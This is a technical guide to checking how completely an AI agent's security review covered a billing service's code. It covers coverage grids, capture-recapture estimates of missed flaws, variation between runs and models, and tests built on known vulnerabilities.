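| Source | Size | Useful for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 6 kinds of threat | Checking that each kind of harm has a column | The coding mistakes that cause the harm |
| CWE Top 25, 2025 edition | 25 weaknesses | Common, serious mistakes | Rarer mistakes, including race conditions |
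| OWASP ASVS 5.0.0 | About 350 requirements | Defences that a web application should have | Rules specific to the program |
| The project's past flaws | Varies | Mistakes that this team tends to make | Mistakes that nobody has noticed |

STRIDE, a method from Microsoft, takes its name from spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. *Repudiation* means that someone can deny an action because the program kept no reliable record of it. These six kinds of attack are too broad to use as columns on their own. Tampering, for instance, could result from injection, a missing access check or two requests arriving at once, and an agent might fill the cell after considering only one of them.

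The US non-profit MITRE runs the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses. Version 5.0 contains 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *CWE Version 5.0 and Schema 8.0 Now Available!* (2026). Using them all would give the billing service 114,720 cells, so most reviewers would start with the annual Top 25. The 2025 edition was still current in late 2026.

MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks missing authorization fourth, up from ninth a year earlier. Seven of the 25 entries are memory errors, which are rare in Python code like the billing service's. The list has no separate entry for race conditions, weak encryption or redirects to untrusted sites. These may well matter to a particular program, since the list is only the top of a longer ranking. MITRE's *2025 “On the Cusp” Weaknesses Insights* (2025) reports that the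 full analysis covered 571 weaknesses.

The list's ranking is a poor guide to which weaknesses to check first. MITRE calculates it from the number of published vulnerabilities of each type and their average severity, not from what attackers use. Running attackers' text as an operating-system command ranks only ninth, yet it has 20 entries in a catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, more than any other weakness on the list. Missing authorization has no entries in that catalogue.

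ASVS, the Application Security Verification Standard, lists defences an application should have, such as protection against operating-system command injection. The latest stable version, 5.0.0, was released in May 2025 and has about 350 requirements in 17 categories, according to Intertek's *OWASP Release Version 5.0 of the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)*. Many of them, such as those on how a program stores passwords, need checking only once for the whole program rather than at every entry point. Requirement numbers can change between versions, so OWASP's *Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)* recommends including the version when citing a requirement, as in v5.0.0-1.2.5.

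The project's past flaws may be listed in its issue tracker, old penetration-test reports and incident records. Unlike the other sources, these records reflect how this particular team works, but they are biased towards whatever earlier testers looked for.

For the billing service, the reviewer leaves out the Top 25's memory errors and groups most of the rest into eight columns. ASVS has requirements on cryptography, so the reviewer extends the column on exposed data to cover weak encryption. The service once charged customers twice when they pressed a button twice, so the reviewer adds a ninth column for repeated or simultaneous requests. The reviewer then checks the columns against STRIDE, finds that none covers repudiation, and adds a tenth for missing records of who did what.

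### The billing service's grid

With 120 entry points and ten classes, the grid has 1,200 cells. The reviewer places the agent's existing verdicts in it, using only reasons that concern the class in question:

| Weakness class | Does not apply | Has a verdict | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | 15 | 100 | 5 |
| Authorization | 10 | 72 | 38 |
| Injection | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| File handling | 90 | 25 | 5 |
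| Requests to an attacker's chosen address | 80 | 30 | 10 |
| Attacks through a user's browser | 25 | 90 | 5 |
| Exposed data or weak encryption | 20 | 70 | 30 |
| Exhausting the service's resources | 0 | 58 | 62 |
| Repeated or simultaneous requests | 0 | 35 | 85 |
| Missing records | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 300 | 630 | 270 |

Coverage of attack vectors is

630 / (1,200 − 300) = 70%

Coverage varied widely between kinds of attack. The agent considered injection at every entry point, but it considered repeated or simultaneous requests at only 29% of them. If it wrongly marked another 100 blanks as "does not apply", coverage would rise to 630 / 800, or 79%, without any further work. A reviewer should therefore check some of the cells marked "does not apply" as well as the blanks.

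### From a blank cell to a flaw

Some of the 270 blanks matter much more than others. The reviewer sorts them by *exposure*, meaning who could attempt the attack, and by the harm it would do if it worked:

| Who could attempt it | Serious harm | Moderate harm | Minor harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone on the internet | 9 | 21 | 15 |
| Any customer | 24 | 66 | 45 |
| Only staff or internal systems | 12 | 38 | 40 |

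Serious harm here means losing money or exposing many customers' data. The reviewer starts with the 33 cells where a customer or a stranger could do serious harm, then moves on to the other 12 cells in that column. Exposure depends on where the data comes from, so a nightly job that processes text that customers typed belongs in the second row.

One of the 24 cells in the second row is authorization for the route that changes refund bank details. Its code is short:

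```python
def set_refund_bank(user, account, bank):
    check_format(bank)
    save_refund_bank(account, bank)
```

The agent had read this function in full, discussed it, and correctly ruled out injection. The reviewer now asks the agent which line stops one customer from changing another's bank details, and no line does. Logged in as one test customer, the reviewer sends another test customer's account number with new bank details, and the service accepts them. An attacker could use this to collect other people's refunds. Adding `require_access(user, account)` as the first line fixes the flaw, and the report now has 13 findings.

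A cell with a verdict can still be wrong. The agent marked the authorization cell for `charge_batch` as a pass, but the reason it gave is false.

The same can happen when an agent is told which weakness to look for. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026), six models made 90 attempts in total on a WordPress plugin with a cross-site scripting flaw, and none found it. Two of the five prompts named cross-site scripting as the weakness to find. The plugin's code made users' text safe to display, then altered it in a way that made it dangerous again. Models that examined this code saw the protective step and concluded that an attack was impossible. The affected feature was also off by default, which may have led some models to ignore it.

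OpenAI distinguishes between finding that a check exists and showing that it works. For the cells with the most serious consequences, the reviewer should ask the agent to try to defeat the check, not just point to it.

### Comparing similar entry points

A missing check is often easy to notice when similar code includes it. Peter Stöckli of GitHub told Zorz that AI models are especially good at spotting such inconsistencies, such as an endpoint that lacks an access check that similar endpoints have. This was one reason GitHub's audits began with authentication and authorization.

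In the billing service, three routes deal with refund bank details:

| Route | Calls `require_access` |
|---|---|
| View the details | Yes |
| Change the details | No |
| Delete the details | Yes |

The reviewer can make this comparison for the whole service by listing every handling function that receives an account number and marking those that never call `require_access`. Some will omit the call for a good reason, such as a decorator that does the same job, and the rest need a closer look.

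This method is quick, and it works even if the agent wrongly marked the cell clean. It can't detect a missing check if every similar route lacks it too, because then none of them looks unusual. It would also pass `charge_batch`, which does call `require_access`.

### Starting from what is worth protecting

The grid starts where an attacker could enter. *Asset-first tracing* starts from something valuable, such as customers' bank details or the ability to charge a card, and works backwards:

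1. Find every function that reads, changes or uses the asset.
2. Follow the callers of each function back to an entry point.
3. For each path, write down everyone who can start it and the line that stops everyone else.
4. Ask the asset's owner whether all those people should have access.

Suppose four paths lead to customers' bank details. Three are expected: the customer's own page, the refund process and an export for the accounts department. The fourth is a search page for support staff. The verdict in its authorization cell is sound, because the page checks that the caller works in support. But the tracing shows that all 200 support employees can look up any customer's bank details, although only the five who handle refunds need them. Whether this is a flaw depends on who should have access, so the reviewer has to ask someone who knows.

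The list of callers used for the tracing may be incomplete, so the reviewer should also check the database's permissions. These may show another program that reads the same table.

### Flaws that do not fit in one cell

Some attacks involve several components. In the billing service, customers can enter a company name, which a nightly job copies into a spreadsheet for the accounts department. If the name starts with an equals sign, the spreadsheet program may treat it as a formula and run it. The agent could approve the web route because the query uses parameters, and approve the job because its data comes from the service's own database. Both reasons are true, but the agent would not have checked what happens to the name in the spreadsheet. To cover such cases, the reviewer can add a row wherever one component passes customers' data to another.

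The components may be in different repositories, so a review limited to one repository could find every flaw inside it and still miss those that arise from how programs interact. When Cloudflare's system finds a flaw in shared code, a tracing agent checks whether outside input can reach the flaw, and the system starts new searches in the repositories that use that code. This requires an accurate record of which programs depend on which.

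*Race conditions* are flaws that depend on the timing of events. Suppose a customer with €100 of credit asks to withdraw it and uses it to pay an invoice at the same moment. If both requests read the balance before either reduces it, the customer spends the €100 twice. The grid has a column for simultaneous requests, but an agent might test only two withdrawals at once, not a withdrawal alongside a payment. The 120 entry points form 7,140 pairs, too many to check one by one. It is easier to list the values that several requests can change, such as balances and discount codes, and examine the entry points that share each one.

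A *business-logic* flaw is one where the code does what its author intended but breaks a rule of the business. For example, a customer uses a half-price voucher to buy a €200 subscription for €100, cancels the next day, and receives a €200 refund. ASVS has a category for validation and business logic, but a general standard can't contain one company's voucher rules. The people who run the service have to supply them, preferably as statements that should always be true, such as "Total refunds never exceed total payments." Each rule becomes an extra row, and the agent has to look for any sequence of requests that breaks it.

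New types of attack are harder to check for, since nobody can make a column for something they haven't thought of. Galea Curmi and Wilde gave their agents a prompt with 26 named categories and a last row for anything else. The agents found 265 confirmed security flaws, and the largest group was 68 ways around the program's guardrails and policies. None of the 26 categories describes that group, so a reviewer who used only those categories as the columns of a grid could have filled every cell without considering it.

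Cloudflare deals with this by starting with about ten built-in classes and letting an agent add others specific to the program. The billing service's reviewer can do the same, and can also leave space for flaws that fit none of the classes. That space shouldn't count towards coverage, because nobody can say when all such flaws have been found.

### How much to tell the agent

Specialists disagree about how much direction helps, so it is unclear whether to give the agent a grid at the start, even if the grid is a good way to check its review.

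Neef and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for telling a model what to look for. They chose four WordPress plugins, each with one known flaw, and gave the models five prompts. One prompt was little more than "Find vuln." In others, they asked for common kinds of web flaw, and in two they named the exact kind that the plugin contained. Naming the kind generally improved detection, while longer instructions made little difference. Cloudflare similarly concluded, in an earlier post quoted in Hacker News' *Project Glasswing*, that an agent told only to find vulnerabilities in a repository tends to wander and that a narrower task gives better findings.

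However, a reviewer doesn't know in advance which kind of flaw the code contains. Neef and colleagues suggest repeating the prompt for each common kind, which amounts to working through the grid one column at a time. Taking the columns separately matters. In the experiment by Pushkar and colleagues, the prompt defined the Top 25 weaknesses and told the models to identify them all, and older models missed more than half the flaws in crowded files.

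However, Stöckli told Zorz that older models needed more prompting, but that too many instructions can now limit a model's creativity. GitHub's team tests prompts against each other and removes any instruction that shows no benefit. OpenAI similarly argues that an agent given another scanner's findings before it starts may spend too much effort where the scanner already looked, and may only confirm or dismiss those findings instead of investigating for itself. A list of weakness classes is less restrictive than a list of findings, but it could have a similar effect.

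Galea Curmi and Wilde tested both short and long instructions. The short prompt simply asked for security vulnerabilities. The long one added the 27-row table, a severity scale, advice on avoiding false alarms and a catalogue of ways to bypass logins. In a third condition, the agent also received the map of function calls. The table shows the average number of confirmed security flaws over two runs:

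| Model | Short prompt | Long prompt | Long prompt and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |

The long prompt helped every model, which counts against the idea that a checklist always narrows the search. But it helped GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four, by only 6.5 flaws, and that model's two runs with the short prompt differed by 16. Adding the map lowered the average for three models. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the table of weaknesses, because the long prompt added much else. The long prompt also included an instruction to look for any security issue, including subtle ones, so it was not a closed checklist.

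These results suggest that weaker models benefit most from detailed instructions. They don't show whether a long checklist would help or hinder the leading models of late 2026, which are much more capable than GPT-5.5. Even if an open search produces more findings, it has a disadvantage for the reviewer because the agent doesn't have to record which attacks it considered and ruled out.

### An open search followed by a grid

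A reasonable compromise is to let the agent search freely first and use the grid afterwards. For the open search, the agent gets a short brief that explains the service and what is worth protecting. The reviewer saves the findings and working notes, then enters the verdicts in the grid. New sessions examine the empty cells, each taking one weakness class and a manageable group of entry points. The grid can't narrow the open search because that search has already finished, and the agent in a new session isn't influenced by what the earlier one focused on.

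In the billing service, the open search produced the original 12 findings, and the grid led to `set_refund_bank`. Combining the two doesn't help with `charge_batch`, whose authorization cell was already filled in, or with the voucher refund, which has no column. To catch those, the reviewer would need to challenge the evidence in the riskiest filled cells and add the business rules as rows.

The additional searches also cost money. Cloudflare reports that each pass to fill gaps costs roughly half as much as the initial search. A reviewer with a small budget could send back only the 45 blanks that could have serious consequences and record the other 225 as not examined.

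None of this evidence compares an open search followed by a grid with two open searches on the same total budget. A team could make that comparison on an old version of its own code whose flaws it now knows. Both methods should start from the same open search, so that any difference comes from how the agent uses the rest of the budget. If the second open search finds more of the known flaws than the grid does, the team should give more of the budget to open search and use the grid mainly to record what the agent considered.

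## Running the review again and using other models

The agent read `charge_batch`, considered authorization and reached the wrong verdict, so neither the log nor the grid exposed the flaw. Repeating the review with the same model or another might produce a different verdict. The overlap between the flaws found in each run gives a rough estimate of how many remain undiscovered.

### How much identical runs differ

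In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM (2026) scanned an old version of Pillow, a Python image library, ten times with the same small model, GPT-5 mini. Their tool turns the fixes for published vulnerabilities into rules. Ordinary code lists the places in a program that match a rule, and the model judges whether each one contains a bug. The model received the same 8,115 places every time, grouped in the same way, so any difference between runs came from its judgements.

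The ten runs each reported a similar number of locations, between 125 and 147, but the locations varied from run to run. Together the runs reported 243 different locations. Only 56 of them appeared in every run, and 55 appeared in just one.

| Number of runs | Average share of the 243 locations reported |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55.3% |
| 3 | 75.8% |
| 5 | 85.7% |
| 10 | 100% |

A second run added 32 locations on average, and a third added 18. The experiment stopped before any testing on the running program, so these locations are all suspicions and may include many false alarms.

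When one run left out a location that another had reported, the model had nearly always examined it and judged it harmless. The model judged locations together if they were in the same file and matched the same rule, and when its verdict on one changed between runs, its verdicts on the others tended to change too. A reviewer who asks for a verdict on every function should therefore keep the batches small, so that one bad judgement affects fewer functions.

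*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test by Snyk, which sells a code scanner. Five configurations of Claude models, all now well behind the best, each reviewed ten small JavaScript applications five times. Snyk used its own scanner's findings as the reference, so a "matched" finding is one that both the model and the scanner reported. Of 158 matched findings, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of 161 unmatched findings, only 22 appeared in all five, and 80 appeared in just one.

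It is unsafe to treat repeated findings as real and one-off findings as noise, as two of the applications show. In one, all 25 model runs reported SQL injection in a function that only prints the query and returns an empty list, so there was no database to attack. In another, all 25 runs reported SQL injection that Snyk's scanner had missed, and Tal and colleagues think this flaw is probably real. The models were equally consistent in both cases, so telling them apart requires reading the code.

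Models can also miss the same flaws in every run. On the largest application, Claude Opus 4.6 at its high setting got the same score in all five runs and never reported any of the path-traversal flaws on Snyk's list. These flaws let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. A sixth run would probably have missed them too.

### How much different models differ

Echo, a company that sells security-hardened software, compared three models in November 2026: Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3. The models searched three widely used open-source projects with the same instructions and tools. According to Echo's press release, which appears as IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026), they first reported 446 possible flaws. Echo then removed repeated reports, unreachable issues, documented behaviour and false alarms, as Mitchell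 (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, explains. That left 121 issues:

| Found by | Issues |
|---|---|
| One model | 100 |
| Two models | 20 |
| All three models | 1 |

One of these issues shows how such differences arise. A malformed 512-byte input could crash a service that used one of the projects to build archive files. Echo researcher Yuval Saggie said in an interview that GLM-5.3 never opened the relevant code, GPT-5.6 Sol read it while looking for another kind of attack, and only Mythos found the flaw (Smith, 2026, *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped*). A log would have shown that GLM-5.3 skipped the code, and a grid of attack vectors might have shown that GPT-5.6 Sol had not checked it for this kind of attack.

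Echo has a commercial interest in the result because one of its products runs several models on the same code. Each model scanned each project only once, so nobody can tell how much of the disagreement would have appeared between two runs of a single model.

Wu and colleagues could separate the effect of changing models from the effect of repeating the review, and in their test the choice of model mattered little. They gave six other models the same 8,115 places in Pillow. One run of GPT-5 mini reported 78% of the locations that the much more expensive GPT-5.5 reported, almost the same as the 79% overlap between two runs of GPT-5 mini. Ten runs of GPT-5 mini together included nearly everything that the stronger models reported.

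IBM's results probably contrast with Echo's because IBM's tool chose the places to check and the models only judged them, whereas Echo's models also decided where to look. Two other results are consistent with this explanation. When Wu and colleagues ran OpenAI's Codex security tool on Pillow ten times, its findings recurred much less often than those of their own tool. *Needles and haystacks*, by Semgrep, another scanner vendor, describes a test on a known bug. Given whole files, two of the models each succeeded where the other failed. When the models received single functions, all three leading models in the test identified the right function and the nature of the bug.

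A model may also be unable to recognise a particular flaw even when it examines the code that contains it. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports a test on a known bug in the OpenBSD operating system, in which Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in all three runs and GPT-5.4 failed every time. A reviewer who repeated the review with GPT-5.4 would have got consistent results that all missed the bug.

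Running the same model again is most useful for finding flaws that it sometimes catches, while a different model is more useful for flaws that the first one never catches. No model is clearly the best choice for every codebase. The News International's *No single AI model wins at vulnerability detection* (2026) describes an academic comparison of 11 models on Android, connected-device and blockchain code, in which none was reliably ahead.

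A model's price is also a poor guide to what it will find. Echo's searches cost about $303 with Mythos, $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 with GLM-5.3, yet GLM-5.3 found confirmed issues that Mythos missed. But repeating a review even once can be expensive for very large programs. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that a single run over the Linux kernel cost $1.2 million and confirmed 948 flaws.

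### Estimating how many flaws remain

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and later making a second catch. If 60% of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably included about 60% of the fish. A reviewer can use the same method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate the number of flaws.

Suppose the reviewer repeats the open search of the billing service in a new session, without access to the first report. The first run found 12 real flaws. The second finds 10, including 6 of the original 12. One of the other four is `set_refund_bank`, which the grid had already exposed.

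| | Second run found it | Second run missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First run found it | 6 | 6 |
| First run missed it | 4 | Unknown |

The two runs found 16 different flaws, which rules out the possibility that the original 12 were all there were. The table also gives an estimate of the first run's recall. It found 6 of the 10 flaws that the second run found, or 60%. If it found 60% of all flaws, and that came to 12, the total is 20. This is the *Lincoln–Petersen* estimate:

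estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

The unknown cell would then contain 20 − 16 = 4 flaws. With small numbers, this formula tends to give totals that are too high, and it fails completely if the runs have no flaw in common. The *Chapman* estimate corrects for this:

estimated total = (12 + 1) × (10 + 1) / (6 + 1) − 1 ≈ 19

Neither figure is precise. Lincoln–Petersen would have given 24 if the runs had shared 5 flaws instead of 6, and 17 if they had shared 7. The usual 95% range for the Chapman estimate extends up to about 25, and the total cannot be below the 16 flaws already found.

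With three or more runs, a reviewer can use *Chao2*, a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed:

estimated total = S + ((t − 1) / t) × Q1² / (2 × Q2)

Here S is the number of different flaws found, t is the number of runs, Q1 is the number of flaws that exactly one run found, and Q2 is the number that exactly two runs found. To see where the formula comes from, suppose there are N flaws and each has the same chance, p, of turning up in any run. The expected numbers are:

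found by no run = N × (1 − p)^t

found by one run = N × t × p × (1 − p)^(t − 1)

found by two runs = N × t × (t − 1) / 2 × p² × (1 − p)^(t − 2)

If we square the second line and divide by twice the third, p² cancels, leaving the first line multiplied by t / (t − 1). Multiplying by (t − 1) / t then gives the number of flaws that no run found. In the billing service, t is 2, Q1 is 10 and Q2 is 6, so the formula gives about 4.2 missed flaws. Adding the 16 that were found gives a total of about 20, in line with the other estimates.

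### How false findings inflate the estimate

Applied to Echo's counts, Chao2 gives

121 + (2 / 3) × 100² / (2 × 20) ≈ 288

This suggests that 167 issues are still waiting for someone to find them. The figure is fragile because it depends on the square of the number of issues that only one model reported, and false alarms are likely to collect in exactly that group. Suppose 50 of those 100 issues were false and everything else was real. The list would shrink from 121 to 71, and the estimate would fall to

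71 + (2 / 3) × 50² / (2 × 20) ≈ 113

Removing 50 false issues would thus cut the estimate by 175.

Some of Echo's 121 issues are probably false. The models had rated 55 of them high or critical, and Echo tried to exploit all 55. Saggie told Smith that 31 kept their rating, the attacks on 11 worked but did much less damage than predicted, and the attacks on 13 failed. GLM-5.3, one of the three models in the comparison, wrote the attacks. The estimate of 288 also counts trivial and critical issues equally, so it would be a poor forecast of the number of serious flaws even if every issue were real.

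Careless matching has a similar effect. If one run describes the invoice flaw as "missing authorization" and another calls it "exposed customer data", a script may count two flaws, each found by one run, instead of one flaw found by both. The reviewer should match findings by function and cause before looking at the estimate.

The estimate will also be too high if the runs divide the work. If one run looks only for injection flaws and another only for authorization flaws, they will have almost no findings in common, even if few flaws remain undiscovered. For this calculation, each run needs to have the same scope and be free to report any kind of flaw.

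### Why shared blind spots make the estimate too low

Once the reviewer has confirmed and matched the findings, the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. The formulas treat missed flaws as similar to the ones found, but flaws that every run misses are usually harder to find.

Suppose the billing service has 40 flaws. Sixteen are fairly obvious, and each run has a 75% chance of catching any one of them. The model can't recognise the other 24 at all. On average, each run finds 12 flaws and shares 9 with the other run, so the Lincoln–Petersen estimate is

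12 × 12 / 9 = 16

The estimate counts the obvious flaws exactly but leaves out all the others. More runs of the same kind would only make the reviewer more confident in the wrong total.

From the ten runs on Pillow, Wu and colleagues used Chao2 to estimate that their tool could report about 302 locations. By that estimate, the runs had already reported 80% of them. But developers had since disclosed and fixed 21 vulnerabilities in that version of Pillow, and only 5 reached the stage where the model judged them. The ten runs together reported 4 of those 5, and a typical run reported 1.

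| Measure | Result after ten runs |
|---|---|
| Share of the locations that the tool could report, by the Chao2 estimate | 80% |
| Share of the later-disclosed vulnerabilities | 4 of 21 (19%) |

The tool could not reach the other 16 vulnerabilities. It never listed 14 of them as places to judge, in eight cases because it had no rule for that kind of weakness. An automatic filter removed the other two. Even unlimited runs could have added only one more. Wu and colleagues say that the figure of 302 covers what their tool can reach and does not estimate the total number of vulnerabilities in Pillow.

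Using different tools and models helps with this problem but doesn't solve it. The same researchers tested five combinations of tool and model on an old version of wolfSSL, a library that encrypts network connections. They checked the results against 64 vulnerabilities that wolfSSL's developers later disclosed. The best combination found 33, and all five together found 43, missing the other 21. Four of the 21 were in files that none of the tools could parse. Another involved reusing a number that must be different for each message the program encrypts, which is hard to see by examining one function call at a time.

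The reviewer gave every run on the billing service the same repository, so the runs may all miss problems that appear only outside it, such as a company name starting with an equals sign becoming a formula in the accounts department's spreadsheet. The runs may also share reasoning errors, even with different models. For example, `charge_batch` does call `require_access`, and a second model may assume as readily as the first that the call covers every row.

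A reviewer should therefore read the estimate of 20 as "probably at least 20". An estimate well above the number of confirmed flaws is a good reason to keep looking. If the two numbers are close, the runs have found most of what such runs can find, but there could still be many flaws that they miss. To measure that blind spot, the reviewer needs flaws known independently of the runs, such as those disclosed later or planted as a test.

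### Asking a model what is missing

A cheaper option is to give a second model the code and the first report and ask what the report left out, but language models have been bad at this kind of question. In 2025, the AbsenceBench test gave models an original document beside an edited copy. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. Models scored between 86% and 99.5% at spotting inserted text, depending on the type of document, but their scores were 56.9% lower on average when they had to spot removed text. The test's creators suggested that this happens because the models process text by attending to pieces of it, and a gap provides no piece to attend to. Marking each gap with a placeholder helped a lot, but a reviewer would need to know where the gaps were to mark them.

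Those models are old now, but Fox and colleagues found the same weakness in August 2026, in a setting closer to a report review. Some doctors use AI to write up their consultations, and a second model, known as a *judge*, checks the note against the transcript. The researchers prepared pairs of notes that were identical except that one either lacked a fact from the consultation, such as an allergy, or contained something false.

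They tested eight designs for the judge, which varied in whether the instructions mentioned completeness, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. They measured how often the judge rated the flawed note below the good one, counting ties as half, so guessing would score 0.50. The designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on false statements and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Asking eight times improved the best design only slightly.

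Performance improved when the researchers changed the task. A model first listed the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and then the judge checked whether the note contained each one. The next table shows how often different methods flagged a single note, with nothing to compare it with except the transcript:

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
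|---|---|---|
| Score for accuracy and completeness, eight answers | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Yes-or-no verdict on accuracy and completeness, eight answers | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| List of facts, then a check of each one | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One long prompt that tells the model to list and check the facts | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The yes-or-no judge found the most omissions, but it also flagged almost a third of the complete notes, so its warnings were little evidence that something was missing. The two methods that use a list are clearly better, but the better one still missed nearly two-thirds of the incomplete notes. The long prompt became useful only when the researchers gave the model room to reason. The eight simple designs didn't have that room, so a leading model of late 2026 that reasons at length might do better than they did with an open question.

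Two of the failures are relevant to scope lists. In one crude version of the method, the model checked about 62 facts per consultation, many of them too minor for a doctor to write down, and flagged 98.7% of complete notes as incomplete. A scope list full of trivial rows would make nearly every review look incomplete. Both list methods also failed when the note mentioned the missing fact in passing elsewhere. A report on the billing service could mention the payment queue in its introduction but give no verdict on it, so the reviewer should ask for the verdict and the evidence behind it.

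The method carries over better to finding areas the review didn't cover than to finding flaws it missed. The missing allergy is in the consultation transcript, just as the payment queue is in a list of entry points. A flaw that nobody has noticed isn't on any list, so the second model has to examine the code again, and the first report can influence what it finds.

### What happens when the second model sees the first verdicts

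Models can show automation bias too. In October 2026, Liu and Gao tested this in *Trusting the Tool*, using notes from a static analyser. They asked models whether C and C++ functions were safe, when some were vulnerable and others had already been repaired. In some tests they altered the notes. A *false assurance* said that a vulnerable function contained the check it lacked, and a *false alarm* said that a repaired function lacked a check it had. Reading the function was enough to refute either kind.

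For one model, DeepSeek's deepseek-chat, the results were:

| Functions | Correct with true notes | Correct with false notes |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable, with a false assurance | 75% | 64% |
| Repaired, with a false alarm | 67% | 79% |

False alarms made the model more accurate, apparently because it searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. False assurances gave it a reason to stop searching, and it disputed only 28% of them in its answers, compared with 80% of the false alarms.

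Liu and Gao tested 11 model configurations. In many of them, false assurances reduced the detection of vulnerable functions, by up to 19 percentage points, while false alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. A few models seemed unaffected by false assurances, partly because they called nearly every function vulnerable regardless of the notes.

An agent's clean verdicts are assurances of this kind. The first agent wrote that `charge_batch` "checks access to each account before charging it", and a second model that reads this sentence may accept it without checking the code. Liu and Gao tested analyser notes on single functions, so the effect of another agent's report on a review of a whole codebase could be larger or smaller. Withholding the report probably reduces the second model's accuracy very little, because even true notes raised accuracy by only about 2 points.

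Warning the model is a less dependable solution. When Liu and Gao presented the assurances as claims that the model still had to verify, accuracy under false assurances rose by 18 points in one experiment but by only 7 points on new functions, which could have been chance. A separate checking step worked better. One call to the model compared each note with the code, and a later call judged the function after seeing which notes the code contradicted. This raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66% on new functions. A second model improved by half as much, which could also have been chance.

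When told to compare each note in one set with the code, deepseek-chat rejected 76% of the false assurances and only 2% of the true ones. It was much less reliable on warnings, rejecting 45% of the analyser's true concerns. The reviewer can therefore use a separate check like this to challenge clean verdicts, but should not use it to dismiss findings.

### Setting up the second review

1. Start a new session on the same commit, with the same brief and scope as the first open search. Leave out the first report, the grid and the working notes, and remove any files or comments that the first agent added to the repository.

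2. Use a model from a different developer if the budget allows only one more open search. For narrow questions about named functions, several runs of a cheaper model may be better value. One run of GPT-5 mini in IBM's test cost about $161, compared with $900 for GPT-5.5.

3. Confirm the new findings, then combine the lists. A rule that keeps only what most runs agree on would have discarded 100 of Echo's 121 issues. A finding from one run needs a proof of concept, and so does a finding from every run.

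4. Estimate the total from the confirmed flaws, and record the counts behind it.

5. Ask closed questions about the code that every run passed as clean.

A closed question names a piece of code and asks for something that the model can point to. It should also allow the answer "none", so that the model does not have to invent a safeguard:

| Open question | Closed question |
|---|---|
| Did the review miss anything? | What verdict does the report give on the function that reads the payment queue, and which log entry supports it? |
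| Is `charge_batch` secure? | Which accounts does `charge_batch` charge, and which of them does it pass to `require_access`? |
| Are refunds safe? | Which line, if any, stops total refunds from exceeding total payments? |

A model has to compare `rows[0]` with the loop below it to answer the second question, so the question would probably expose the flaw. The reviewer doesn't need to suspect `charge_batch` in particular, because they can use a script to ask the same question about every function that calls `require_access`.

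The reviewer can also ask about the reasons the first agent gave for calling functions clean. A new session receives one reason and the function's code, and answers "confirmed", "contradicted" or "unclear", citing the line that settles it. Suppose the reviewer checks 1,000 reasons, of which 20 are false. At the rates Liu and Gao measured for deepseek-chat, the check would reject about 15 of the false reasons and about 20 of the true ones. A person could read those 35 functions in an afternoon, but about five false reasons would remain among the other 965.

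## Measuring the miss rate with known flaws

To measure an agent's recall directly, a reviewer needs code with known flaws. An old version of the program will do if developers later found and fixed flaws in it. Otherwise, the reviewer can copy the current code and plant flaws in the copy. In both cases the agent reviews the code without knowing about the flaws, and its recall is the share of them that it reports.

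### Reviewing an old version

Suppose the billing service's issue tracker lists 15 security flaws that developers fixed over the past three years. Each fix is a commit, and the commit just before it is the last version that contains the flaw. The reviewer exports that version with `git archive`, which leaves out the project's history, and runs the agent on it with the usual brief.

One old version of the code often contains several flaws that developers fixed later. Since 15 full reviews would take a lot of work, the reviewer can pick a date when most of the 15 flaws were already in the code and review that version once.

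The reviewer first has to confirm that each flaw was really there. Yang and colleagues tested eight models on 265 changes that had introduced vulnerabilities. They confirmed the flaws mainly by running the same attack on the program before the change, after it, and after the later repair. The attack had to succeed on the second version and fail on the other two. People judged the 48 cases that automatic checks could not settle, including race conditions that an ordinary run may not trigger.

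Scoring needs similar care. The same researchers also gave the agents repaired versions of the changes. If they had counted any finding in a relevant file as a success, the score would have been meaningless, because the agents would have received credit for finding the flaw in 74.9% of reviews of code that no longer contained it. When a finding had to explain the cause, the agents found the flaw in 63.3% of reviews of the flawed code.

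### Airbnb's test on its own flaws

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, built a test from company records at Airbnb. They collected confirmed flaws from its bug bounty programme (which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws), penetration tests by outside firms, and its own engineers. They kept only flaws with a recorded code change that fixed them.

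A flaw must exist immediately before its fix and be gone immediately after, so a model read the description of each flaw and checked both versions of the code. The researchers kept the flaws the model detected in the first version but not in the second, which gave them 49 repository snapshots.

The researchers also looked for the pull request that had introduced each flaw. A model suggested candidates, and a researcher checked them by hand. Some flaws took several pull requests to create. For example, one might add vulnerable code behind a feature flag and another might turn the flag on. The researchers excluded these flaws, which left 40 pull requests.

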